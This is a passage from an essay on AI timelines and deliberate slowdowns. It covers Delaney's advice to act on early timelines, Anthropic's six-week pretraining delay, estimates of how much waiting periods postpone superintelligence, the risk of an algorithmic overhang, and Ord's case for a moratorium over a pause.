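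The last point is a good reason to do urgent work first. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* notes that people can usually switch to slower work if AI turns out to be further off, but that some slower work, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end. Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early dates slightly stronger than the reasons for focusing on later ones. He suggests acting as if AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance it will have arrived. For Ord, that would be roughly 2033.

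People who agree about when AI will arrive may still choose opposite projects, depending on how dangerous they think it is. Someone who considers catastrophe unlikely overall may think most of the danger lies in an unusually early arrival, and work on that scenario. Someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end badly may instead prepare for a late one, because their work is more likely to make a difference then.

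### What extra time is worth

Taylor and MacAskill expect a later arrival to be safer on the whole. AI progress at that point would probably be slower, institutions would have more warning, and more people would be working on the problem. They report that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Growth at those rates from 2027 to 2045 would make the community between 6 and 55 times larger, although they acknowledge that a movement can die out.

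Delay has downsides too. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A longer wait also leaves more years in which people could use weaker AI to engineer a pandemic, or great powers could go to war over who will build the strongest systems.

The extra time is less useful if a new architecture makes the safety research obsolete. Suppose that research on present models has a 5% chance each year of becoming useless because developers have moved to a different design. Research done 20 years before dangerous AI arrived would have a 36% chance of still being useful by then, compared with 77% for research done five years before. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests delaying the most specialised research if the danger is decades away, without delaying the training of researchers or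 the writing of laws.

A new architecture could also be harder to make safe. Taylor and MacAskill think current methods may be unusually safe, because models that learn from human text gain a deep understanding of human values before developers try to shape their behaviour. They contrast this with an AI that learns from scratch to win strategy games. A new design might also lose the ability to read a model's reasoning, which Ord told Wiblin is an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety.

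The value of a delay therefore depends on its cause. If expensive chips slow progress, researchers get more years to study systems much like those that will eventually be dangerous. But if progress is slow because an idea is missing, they may spend those years studying the wrong systems while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. In the worst case, Byrnes's sudden new method would arrive with the hardware already in place, and almost none of the delay would have helped.

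### Slowing down on purpose

People can also create a delay. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

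Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run is substantial for its position in the race but barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones them by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic didn't stop its research, so most of the work that leads to later models went on. The delay may still be worthwhile for the better security alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

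Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
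| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, 126 days is only about a third of the shortest delay that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk.

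Lifland doesn't think a year or two would be enough either. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal would slow research, require more openness from laboratories and spread power across more companies and countries. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His underlying disagreement with Lifland, like Ng's with Russell, is about how long it takes to prepare.

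Some of the time gained by a deliberate delay can also be lost after it ends. OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested that developers agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor them better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies would go on finding better algorithms without using them, creating what they call an "overhang". If the agreement then broke down, a company could apply these algorithms all at once and quickly return to something close to the old trend. A three-year limit followed by six months of rapid catch-up would still give researchers three more years with weaker systems, but it would leave very little time to respond to problems in the stronger ones. Larsen and colleagues think the delay is harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time prevents. They propose limiting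 research on algorithms as well, or lifting the limits gradually.

Ord would prefer a moratorium to a pause, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. A pause suggests that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. It need not be a permanent ban, which would be difficult to enforce for centuries. Ord has not decided exactly what a moratorium should forbid, but he mentions a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much capability can rise each year, and a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research done by AI.
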